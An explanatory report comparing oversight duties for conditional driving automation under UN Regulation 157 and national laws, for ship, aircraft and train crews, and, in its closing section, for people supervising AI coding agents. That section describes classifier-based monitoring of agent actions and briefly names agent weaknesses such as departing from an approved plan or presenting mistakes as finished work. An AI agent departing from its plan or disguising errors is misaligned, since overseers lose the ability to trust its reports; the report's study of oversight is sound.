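A driver using conditional automation may look away from the road for an hour, provided two kinds of law allow it. Vehicle regulations determine which cars manufacturers may sell with such a system, and traffic law determines what the driver may do while it is on. Germany, Japan and Britain all apply UN Regulation 157 to the vehicle, but each has written its own rules for the driver.

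### Regulation 157, from activation to standstill

The original regulation limited automated driving to 60 km/h. The current version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The later supplements listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) cover matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, not the time a driver has to take over.

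The system is off whenever the car starts, and the driver has to switch it on deliberately. The car must refuse unless all of these conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.
- The road bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.
- The weather and the road are within the system's limits.
- The car has checked itself and found no relevant failure, and its data recorder is working.

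If a condition stops holding during the drive, the car must normally issue a takeover request at once.

The car judges whether the driver is available from signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the controls. If fewer than two kinds of sign have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car must warn the driver immediately, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a request.

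This check doesn't require the driver to look at the road. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in the seat, so the check can show that a person is awake and in place, but not that they could quickly make sense of the traffic.

A takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and it cuts off whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens. Within four seconds the request must escalate and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not normally stop.

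If a driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that they are attentive before handing over control, for example by checking that they are looking at the road ahead or in a mirror. This check is sensible because experiments found that hands on the wheel are weak evidence of readiness. After the handover, the car must not switch automatically to partial automation, which makes confusion about who is steering less likely.

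If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights, brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared in ordinary cases, and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The driver cannot use the system again until they have restarted the car.

The table applies these limits to a driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h. It assumes that the car waits as long as allowed before the request, keeps its speed until the manoeuvre, starts the manoeuvre as soon as allowed and then brakes at the ordinary limit.

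| Seconds since the last sign of availability | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Car warns the driver | 1,083 m |
| 45 | Takeover request | 1,625 m |
| 49 | Request becomes more insistent | 1,769 m |
| 55 | Minimal-risk manoeuvre begins | 1,986 m |
| 64 | Car is stationary | 2,149 m |

A car that recognises closed eyes could react much sooner. But the regulation allows more than two kilometres of driving with no driver available, which is acceptable only if the car can handle that distance alone.

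The driver is also not guaranteed the full ten seconds. Before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must make its request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, ten seconds of driving followed by an ordinary stop cover 524 metres. For an unplanned event, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, however close that is. After a severe failure of the car or its automation, it may begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately.

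### A requirement to recognise every limit

Regulation 157 requires the car to recognise "all situations in which it needs to transition the control back to the driver". In the earlier formula, this means that *a*, the share of dangerous failures that the system announces, must be 100%.

The regulation also requires the car to do some of the work that partial automation leaves to the driver. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. Ford's BlueCruise could not have met this requirement, because it relied on the driver to notice stationary vehicles at motorway speeds.

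Approval, however, doesn't measure *a*. The manufacturer declares which kinds of situation will trigger a request, and a testing organisation examines the documents and tests the car on a track and public roads. These tests are unlikely to produce the hundreds of dangerous failures needed to confirm a share of even 99%. Legal permission to look away therefore depends on engineering arguments about rare failures, supported by a limited number of tests.

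### What the person may do in Germany, Japan and Britain

Since a 2017 amendment, section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls while an approved system drives, provided they stay receptive enough to take over at any time. They must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

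The German Act does not list permitted activities. A driver can stay receptive while watching a film on the car's own screen, but not while asleep. Whether drivers may use phones is less clear, because a separate regulation bans them from picking one up.

Since April 2020, Japan's traffic law has lifted the usual bans on holding a phone and staring at a screen while an automated system is driving. The exemption applies only if the vehicle is in proper working order, the system is within its conditions of use, and the driver could immediately recognise a change in either and take control. A driver who was asleep or in the back seat could not do so.

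Since 2022, Britain's Highway Code has let the user of a self-driving car watch films on its built-in screen. Using a hand-held phone remains illegal. The user must be fit to drive, stay in the driving seat and not become too distracted to take over when the car prompts them to.

These British permissions apply only to cars on an official list. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a car counts as driving itself under a 2018 Act if nobody is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored". Approval under Regulation 157 should normally be enough, but the agency checks each case, including whether the manufacturer has validated the system in Britain and shown that it can follow British traffic rules.

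The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace the list with a fuller system of authorisation. It creates the legal role of "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised feature is driving. The system still needs detailed regulations before it can operate (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*).

| | Germany | Japan | Britain |
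|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held phone | Doubtful | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Film on the car's screen | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sleep | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Leaving the driving seat | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Duty to act without a request | Yes, if the need is obvious | Yes, if conditions of use end or the vehicle becomes defective | None for a user-in-charge under the 2024 Act |

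The laws' differences on phones match the evidence only loosely. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device delayed takeover much more than looking at a mounted screen did, which supports the British rule. A film on a phone also keeps playing during a takeover request, because Regulation 157 controls only the car's own displays.

A passenger can lawfully sleep only in a vehicle that needs nobody on board to respond. Germany has allowed such vehicles in approved areas since 2021. There, a remote "technical supervisor" can authorise a manoeuvre or shut the vehicle down but need not watch it continuously. Britain's 2024 Act provides for journeys without a user-in-charge, for which a licensed operator is responsible. In both countries, the person who must respond is on call outside the car.

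### Why the Law Commissions rejected monitoring

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, laid the groundwork for the British Act in a joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022). They concluded that a car that is safe only if someone monitors it is not self-driving. People are bad at watching passively for rare events, so a law that relied on users to monitor the car would hold them responsible for failing at something they cannot do reliably.

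Responding to a request to take over is easier than watching the road, because a person absorbed in a film can still notice when the film stops, an alarm sounds and the seat vibrates. The Commissions accepted that users could have a duty to respond if the request is clear, interrupts built-in screens and leaves enough time to regain awareness of the traffic. The car must also reduce the danger if the user fails to respond.

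The British approach is intended to keep safety from depending on the user responding to anything except a request from the car. A car that needs human help after a tyre bursts therefore has to ask for it. Under SAE International's definition of Level 3, by contrast, the user should notice a burst tyre even without a request, and German law requires the user to act in obvious circumstances.

The German rule relies partly on the driver, who is in the car anyway and may well feel it lurch. But drivers cannot be sure how absorbed in a film they are allowed to become, because most failures look obvious after a crash and a court may later decide that they should have noticed something. The British rule gives users a clearer duty but relies entirely on the car to detect its own faults. This loses little if cars report nearly all such faults. If cars often miss them, the rule removes a safeguard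 that might work for failures a person can feel, though not for an obstacle that only a watching driver would see.

### The 2026 global regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted one set of rules for automated driving under two treaties. The rules cover Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and a vehicle approved in one of them can be sold in the others. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

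No manufacturer can use Regulation 185 yet. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. An official told AFP that the regulation should enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Regulation 157 sets many numbers, including the four-second and ten-second limits. The global draft set no numerical performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under the new rules, the manufacturer instead has to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sandhu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver.

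With a safety case, the length of the warning can be set to suit the system. A robotaxi that never needs its passenger to take over doesn't need a ten-second rule, and a fast motorway car might need to give more than ten seconds. But a fixed minimum is easy for a regulator to check, while judging a safety case takes expertise and access to the manufacturer's data. Manufacturers may also be able to choose between the two approaches, because a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the new regulation.

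The UN rules still distinguish between users who must respond and users who have no such duty. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, some features need a "fallback user" and others do not. When a feature needs one, the car must verify that the user is ready before transferring control. If the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

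The most useful change may be the reporting required once cars are on sale. Sandhu and colleagues explain that manufacturers will have to report serious events promptly and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the system's permitted conditions. If a car left those conditions without asking the driver to take over, that would be an unannounced failure, even if nobody was hurt. Records of such failures could help regulators estimate *a*, if the car or the manufacturer detects them afterwards.

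### Europe's approval of Tesla's supervised system

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 under Regulation 171, which covers partial automation. Popa reported that by September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system themselves. The approval did not permit drivers to stop watching. Regulation 171, as published by EUR-Lex, describes systems that assist the driver and "never replace the driver", so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car.

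European drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. RDW's assessment took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. That distance could reveal common faults but was far too short to show the rate of fatal ones. Outsiders cannot check how RDW weighed the evidence, because the file has been confidential since 2024 at Tesla's request.

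Under UN Regulation 157, a car that can drive itself only on motorways may let its driver watch a film. Under UN Regulation 171, the driver must watch everything the car does, even though the car may handle far more of the driving on far more kinds of road. Keeping watch becomes harder as such a car performs better. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected in January 2026 when a UN working party endorsed wider rules for supervised systems. The council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) calls the resulting "Level 2++" technology risky.

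### Conditional automation in use

Honda became the first manufacturer to supply customers with an approved Level 3 system in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a system called Traffic Jam Pilot. Drivers could switch it on in slow expressway traffic, below about 30 km/h, and it handed control back when the car exceeded about 50 km/h. Honda stopped making the Legend within about a year.

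Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, with a limit of 60 km/h. It later raised the limit to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark. Both companies have since cut back what they offer at Level 3.

These limits made takeovers safer but left few occasions for using the systems. At 60 km/h in a traffic jam, a car can stop in its lane without surprising many people, since most vehicles around it are also slow or stationary. But drivers who had paid thousands of euros for the system could use it only in motorway traffic jams. BMW's explanation that weak demand made Level 3 unprofitable is therefore plausible, and the withdrawals are not evidence that the systems were dangerous.

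There isn't much evidence that they were safe, either. None of the three companies appears to have published how many hours customers spent with the system on, how often it prompted them to take over or how many failed to respond. Even a perfect record from a small fleet would prove little. If each of the 100 Hondas had used its system for an hour a week for three years without a harmful event, that would add up to 15,600 hours, and the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one event in 5,200 hours.

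A fair comparison would also need crash rates for people driving by hand in the same traffic jams. Few people die in slow motorway traffic, so a comparison with all driving would make any system that works only in such traffic look safer than it is.

### How permission moves responsibility

Under partial automation the driver remains responsible for the driving, but a manufacturer can still be liable. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

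In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

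The jury accepted that McGee had neglected his duty to watch, but also found Tesla at fault for Autopilot's design and warnings. Telling drivers to pay attention therefore may not protect a manufacturer from liability. However, the verdict concerns a single crash and sets no rule for how other juries should divide the blame.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised feature is driving. If the car runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation can be fined or lose its permission to operate. The user keeps other duties, such as insuring the car. The immunity ends if the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed for doing so has run out.

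This immunity applies to criminal law, whereas the Florida case was a civil claim for money. Britain's 2018 Act covers compensation. The insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims do not first have to prove whether the software or its user was at fault. The Florida jury decided the case more than six years after the crash.

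German law shifts less responsibility away from the driver. The person who switches the system on remains the legal driver, even while reading. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must compensate victims regardless of fault, and the 2017 reform doubled the maximum compensation when automation caused the damage. The driver can avoid personal liability by showing they were not at fault, for example because they stayed ready to notice a request to take over and the car gave no request or other obvious sign of trouble.

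The FIA, the worldwide federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The difficult cases will come just after a takeover. A user who has been watching a film might grab the wheel two seconds after a request to take over, steer into the next lane without looking and hit another car. The user may be answerable for the collision because the system is no longer driving, whereas a user who had not yet responded to the request would still have immunity. The law should judge the user who responded by what a careful person could have done with two seconds' knowledge of the traffic, or it will penalise people for responding quickly.

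### Whether a ready driver is a legal fiction

All these laws depend on a person being able to be absorbed in a film and still be ready to drive. Critics can point to the experiments, in which some drivers needed more than ten seconds to take over and others took over quickly but steered without looking. On this view, the laws require a readiness that drivers may not have, and the main effect of that requirement is to provide someone to blame when a takeover goes wrong.

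Defenders of the laws reply that the car must be safe even if the driver never responds. Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving while it asks the driver to take over, to avoid collisions where it safely can, and then to bring itself to a stop. But the driver needs to stay awake only if that automatic stop is sometimes dangerous, in which case safety still depends on the driver.

The driver can still be useful without being reliable. Suppose that a system issues one request an hour, that drivers fail to respond in time to 5% of requests, and that one automatic stop in 10,000 causes harm. Then

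harm per hour = 1 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005

or one harmful event in 200,000 hours. If nobody ever responded, every request would end in an automatic stop, and there would be one harmful event in 10,000 hours. Drivers who respond 95% of the time would therefore reduce this kind of harm 20-fold, although the law could not count on any one of them.

The danger of the stop itself matters just as much. If one stop in 100 caused harm, as it might when a car stops in a fast lane at night, the same drivers would have one harmful event every 2,000 hours. This is a good reason to limit cars that cannot change lanes before stopping to 60 km/h. Cars that can change lanes still face some danger, because a motorway may have no hard shoulder or the next lane may be full.

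The defence is weakest when the car fails without issuing a takeover request. A user lawfully watching a film has no duty to watch for such a failure and will probably miss it. The laws make this acceptable only by requiring the car to detect when it is reaching its limits, and manufacturers have not yet published data showing how often it succeeds.

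## Graded watch duties on ships, in aircraft and on trains

Shipping, aviation and the railways graded the duties of overseers long before cars could steer themselves, and their rules show what authorities require before they let someone stop watching. A ship's officer who sees another vessel on the horizon may have half an hour to act, whereas a driver who gets a takeover request on a motorway may have ten seconds.

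### The bridge watch alarm

At night a single officer may be in charge of a ship's bridge while an autopilot holds the course. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, specified a device to detect whether that officer is still able to do the job. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), the device stays silent for a set period of 3 to 12 minutes, then flashes a light on the bridge. If the officer does not press a reset button within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds without a reset, an alarm loud enough to wake a sleeper sounds where the captain or a back-up officer is. Other crew members get an alarm 90 seconds later, or up to three minutes later on a large ship, where the captain needs longer to reach the bridge.

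If an officer collapses just after pressing the button, the captain's alarm sounds 12.5 minutes later on the longest setting, by which time a ship doing 15 knots has travelled 3.1 nautical miles. On the shortest setting, the ship has travelled 0.9 nautical miles when the alarm sounds. The longest setting may be reasonable in mid-ocean but not in a busy strait, and only the captain should be able to change the setting.

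The reset buttons must be in places with a proper view out, and holding one down does not delay the alarm, so an officer cannot silence it by taping a button down. But an officer could press a button every ten minutes and spend the time in between reading. The officer still has a duty to watch, but the alarm tests only whether someone is there and able to respond, much as a torque sensor in a car tests for a hand on the wheel.

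The 2002 standard included an automatic mode, in which the alarm ran only while the autopilot was steering, although an officer can also fall asleep while steering by hand. According to Lloyd's Register, IMO has since advised ships not to use this mode, because a ship that relies on it cannot comply with SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea.

### Engineers who may sleep

Many ships leave the engine room empty at night. The duty engineer is on call, sleeping in a cabin and getting up if an alarm sounds, but must answer some alarms within minutes.

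IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) set the condition that, as far as is reasonable and practicable, removing the watch should not make the ship less safe. SOLAS made equivalent safety binding. Its rules, reproduced in *Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship* (2024), require it in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring. Canada's regulations, published by Justice Canada, specify the benchmark as continuous control and monitoring by engineers on watch.

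When no engineer is on watch, the equipment has to detect faults, including fire and flooding, deal with urgent ones and call for help if necessary. Marine Insight's *What are the Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship?* lists some of the places that need fire detection, such as the air supply casing of a boiler. The American rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Additional requirements for periodically unattended machinery plants*, emphasises systems that act automatically until the crew can respond, such as back-up power sources that take over. If a malfunction is immediately dangerous, the safety system shuts down the affected machinery.

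SOLAS makes an exception for propulsion, which the safety system may stop only if keeping the engine running could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion. Stopping is not always safe, because a ship that loses its main engine in a narrow channel can run aground.

The alarm also has to reach the engineer. *Boilers and Machinery* (2004), a British regulation, requires an engineers' alarm that is clearly audible in their accommodation. *Maritime Safety Regulations* (New Zealand Gazette, 1989) requires an alarm to continue until someone accepts it, and its light to stay on until someone corrects the fault. Meanwhile an officer is awake on the bridge, where the engine controls and alarms are duplicated, so the ship always has an overseer.

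Too many alarms can undermine the arrangement. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that IMO is considering standards to reduce the number of bridge alerts, which experts blame for alarm fatigue. An engineer woken three times a night by trivial faults loses the sleep that the system was supposed to allow, and may respond more slowly to the next alarm.

### Planned naps in the cockpit

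Airliners also fly for hours with little for the crew to do, and tired pilots sometimes fall asleep without meaning to. NASA tested whether a planned nap would be safer. In *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX*, Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues (1994) studied 21 pilots on Boeing 747 flights across the Pacific with three-person crews. They randomly assigned 12 pilots to be allowed a 40-minute nap during the cruise while the other two crew members flew. The other nine carried on with their usual duties.

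Pilots in the first group fell asleep in 93% of their rest periods and slept for 26 minutes on average. They had 20 minutes to recover before resuming duties, and the rest periods ended at least an hour before descent. In reaction tests during the flights, the nine pilots who did not nap had 124 responses that took more than half a second, about 14 each. The 12 who napped had 81, about seven each. From an hour before descent until landing, recordings of brain waves and eye movements showed 120 brief signs of sleepiness in the nine pilots who did not nap and 34 in the 12 who did.

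Four of the nine pilots who were supposed to stay awake fell asleep, for periods of several minutes to more than ten, while two NASA researchers were in the cockpit. With so few pilots, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 73%, but the result suggests that a ban on napping does not guarantee an alert crew. Crews also cannot reliably judge their own alertness, because pilots who had napped performed better but did not rate themselves as more alert.

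Rosekind and colleagues recommended planned naps for crews of three and did not address crews of two, in which a nap leaves a single pilot awake. European guidance nevertheless allows one of two pilots to nap, a practice called controlled rest. The nap may last up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery, and cabin crew can keep in frequent contact with the pilot who is flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the US Federal Aviation Administration does not authorise naps in a pilot's seat. Pilots may sleep in flight only if the airline carries extra crew, so that two pilots remain on the flight deck. The US Coast Guard and Air Force do permit controlled rest.

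### One pilot alone in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed going further by having one pilot fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, essentially the same test that unattended engine rooms have to pass.

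Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety. Their experiments assumed that the resting pilot would be away for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up properly and be briefed. They identified several difficulties:

- In a simulator study from 1971, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. No available device matches a colleague's ability to do this.
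- Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and pilots in the experiments found it hard to stay out of decisions while they recovered.
- In 80% of the crews in one simulator experiment, pilots reported high levels of fatigue while one was flying alone. Several believed that they had briefly fallen asleep.
- One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.
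- Healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours, and the pilot flying alone could not leave.

Some emergencies during cruise flight also leave little time to react. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time.

These findings don't prove that flying with one pilot awake is dangerous. In the simulator, grogginess after an interrupted rest had no measurable effect on crews' performance, although few crews took part. The manufacturers also hadn't given the researchers details of the equipment they planned to install. But it was up to those who wanted to remove a pilot to prove that doing so was safe, and AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency would wait for more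 research and new technology. EASA now wants evidence from cockpits with two pilots that monitoring and workload-reducing equipment is useful.

### Northwest flight 188

A second pilot is a weaker safeguard if the same thing distracts both. On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 with 144 passengers flew more than 100 miles past its destination, Minneapolis (FlightGlobal, 2010). The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes how both pilots were absorbed in a conversation about a new system for choosing their work schedules. They had opened their laptops, against airline policy, and the first officer was teaching the captain to use the system.

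Earlier, a controller had told the crew to change radio frequency. The first officer acknowledged this but never completed the change, probably because the captain was out of the cockpit and dinner had arrived. The aircraft was out of radio contact for about an hour and 17 minutes. The airline sent eight text messages to the cockpit, which produced a blinking notice but no sound. The pilots also missed at least nine messages on their displays about the aircraft's position. The captain thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes.

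Controllers on the ground were also slow to react. They were supposed to treat an aircraft as possibly suspicious after five minutes without contact, but nearly half an hour passed before one realised the flight was out of touch. Brief losses of contact happened several times a shift and usually resolved themselves. In the end a flight attendant called the cockpit to ask when they would land. By then, according to MPR News' *NTSB* (2009), the military was preparing fighter jets to intercept the aircraft.

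Nobody was hurt, because an airliner on autopilot can cruise safely for a long time, but the steady flight also gave the pilots no reason to look up. If the airline's first message had set off an alarm that sounded until someone answered it, like the one in a ship's engine room, the episode might have ended about 40 minutes earlier.

The case also shows that the value of a second overseer depends on whether the two overseers' lapses are independent. Suppose each of two pilots is inattentive 5% of the time. If their lapses are independent, both will be inattentive at once only 0.25% of the time. If every lapse is a conversation between them, both will be inattentive 5% of the time, the same as one pilot alone.

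### Train drivers who press the pedal half asleep

A train driver has to respond to signals within seconds, so railways check for signs of life far more often than ships do. The traditional dead man's handle stopped the train if the driver let go, but a slumped body or a heavy object could hold it down. The German device, the SIFA, therefore requires the driver to release a pedal or button at least every 35 seconds. A lamp lights after 30 seconds, a horn sounds after 32.5, and the emergency brakes come on at 35. The brakes also come on if the driver lets go for more than five seconds.

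In *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) asked roughly 50 train drivers how they used the SIFA pedal. Some described drivers whose eyes were closed and heads were dropping, and who even snored, but who still worked the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. They said the movement became automatic after several months.

The researchers then put people in a dark, silent chamber with a SIFA pedal and recorded their brain waves. Sample recordings showed people drifting into light sleep, rousing themselves just enough to work the pedal, and drifting off again. One person kept working the pedal at intervals of well under 20 seconds and never triggered a warning. Later tests in similar conditions compared 12 train drivers with 12 lorry drivers who had never used the device. Nine of the train drivers reached light sleep at least once, but only the lorry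 drivers made errors that would have stopped a train. The train drivers had apparently learned through practice to work the pedal without staying alert.

The tests show that a regular, predictable check is poor evidence of attention, because people can respond to it out of habit. They don't show how often drivers pass a signal while half asleep, because the chamber was much more monotonous than a real cab and the participants had no signals to obey.

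Automated actions can defeat a device meant to check that a train's engineer is alert. At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, two Union Pacific freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing the engineer and conductor of one and seriously injuring the crew of the other. According to the NTSB's *Railroad Accident Report*, the engineer and conductor who died had fallen asleep and missed signals to slow down and stop. Their locomotive had a device that should have applied the brakes if the engineer did nothing for too long, but an automatic horn kept it from working. In Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016), the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that such devices treated automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

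More frequent checks would catch shorter lapses, and New Zealand's accident investigators, TAIC, once recommended that the operator Tranz Rail make its vigilance device better at guarding against microsleeps. But checks also take up attention. ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle* describes an Australian complaint that prompts came as often as every 25 seconds on long journeys. Drivers had to look away from the track to check the vigilance light, and could miss a signal.

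### What has to be in place before the duty relaxes

| Arrangement | What the overseer may do | Check or safeguard | If the overseer does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's bridge | Keep watch only | Reset every 3 to 12 minutes | Ship sails on while alarms summon others |
| Unattended engine room | Sleep | Alarms, back-up machinery, officer awake on the bridge | Dangerous machinery shuts down |
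| Controlled rest in Europe | One pilot sleeps for up to 45 minutes | Other pilot awake, contact with cabin crew | Autopilot flies on |
| German train with SIFA | Keep watch only | Release every 35 seconds | Train stops |

The train driver has the least freedom of anyone in the table, even though stopping is usually safe for a train because signals keep other trains off the same stretch of track. The SIFA detects when a driver has stopped pressing, but not when the train is about to pass a red signal. The NTSB concluded that positive train control, which brakes a train automatically when the crew fails to obey a signal, would have prevented the Hoxie collision. A ship's engineer can sleep because sensors monitor the machinery itself, whereas a bridge alarm or a SIFA monitors only the person.

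The extra time a slow hazard allows is useful only if someone learns of the hazard before that time runs out. The pilots of flight 188 had more than an hour to respond, far longer than any driver gets, but did nothing until the intercom rang. Rutten and colleagues point out that the hardest failures for a pilot to detect are those that trigger no alert, such as a false position caused by someone interfering with satellite navigation signals. Detecting such failures still depends on a person who keeps watching, even when nothing urgent happens for hours.

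### Lapses that leave no record

Accident files can show how a safeguard fails, as at Hoxie, but they are poor evidence of how well it usually works. IMO justified its bridge alarm by saying it could prevent many accidents, but gave no number. Suppose that an officer falls asleep in one watch out of 500, and that one such sleep in 1,000 ends in a collision or grounding. A fleet of 20 ships, each with six watches a day, would then have an accident about once every 11 years. An alarm that prevented half of these accidents would reduce that to about one every 23 years, and the company could not distinguish the improvement from luck for decades.

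The rarity of accidents is also weak evidence that overseers stay alert. Leach writes in *High tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers* that microsleeps cause few rail accidents, but that people don't notice having them. A microsleep is one possible cause of the 2016 tram derailment at Sandilands in London, which killed seven people. On other journeys, a driver may nod off for two seconds on a straight track without crashing or noticing. NASA detected its four sleeping pilots only because it had attached electrodes to their heads.

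## People who supervise AI software agents

An AI software agent carries out a task by acting on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or visiting websites. Its overseer is usually the person who gave it the task. An agent's software can log every approval, refusal and interruption, so its maker can measure how people supervise it. Many of the available figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code.

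### Five forms of supervision

| Form | What the overseer does | Nearest duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Allows or refuses every command | Respond | Overseer may click without reading |
| Approving a plan | Accepts or changes a plan before work starts | None while the agent works | Agent may depart from the plan |
| Watching live | Follows actions as they appear | Watch | Actions may come too fast to follow |
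| Being called | Answers when the agent asks or a safeguard stops it | On call | Agent may miss its own mistake |
| Reviewing afterwards | Checks the finished work before using it | None while the agent works | Mistakes can look like finished work |

An approval prompt resembles a takeover request, except that the agent waits indefinitely for an answer, so a slow overseer delays the work but doesn't make it more dangerous.

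For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent live. They tended to give it small tasks that it finished quickly, which left little to watch. When an agent went off track, correcting it mid-task often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

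The supervisors put more effort into the work before and after the agent ran. Beforehand, some listed things the agent must never delete or drafted a plan with it. Afterwards they reviewed the code, but often took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

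The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and developers who now leave agents working for hours may supervise them differently.

### From Watch Mode to working overnight

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser. On sensitive sites such as email, its Watch Mode required the user to keep watching. This simple form of attention monitoring paused the agent if the user became inactive or moved to another page.

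Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains the drawback: "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a second AI model, called a classifier, screens the riskier actions and is supposed to block ones such as deleting shared data or sending private code to an outside site. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and prompts the user.

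Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, was already using the mode to run research agents overnight, and reviewed their work in the morning.

In less than two years, the usual arrangement had changed from requiring the overseer to be present to allowing them to be asleep. Better models made this practical but not necessary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a company could require the overseer of the same model either to watch it or only to be on call.

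### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

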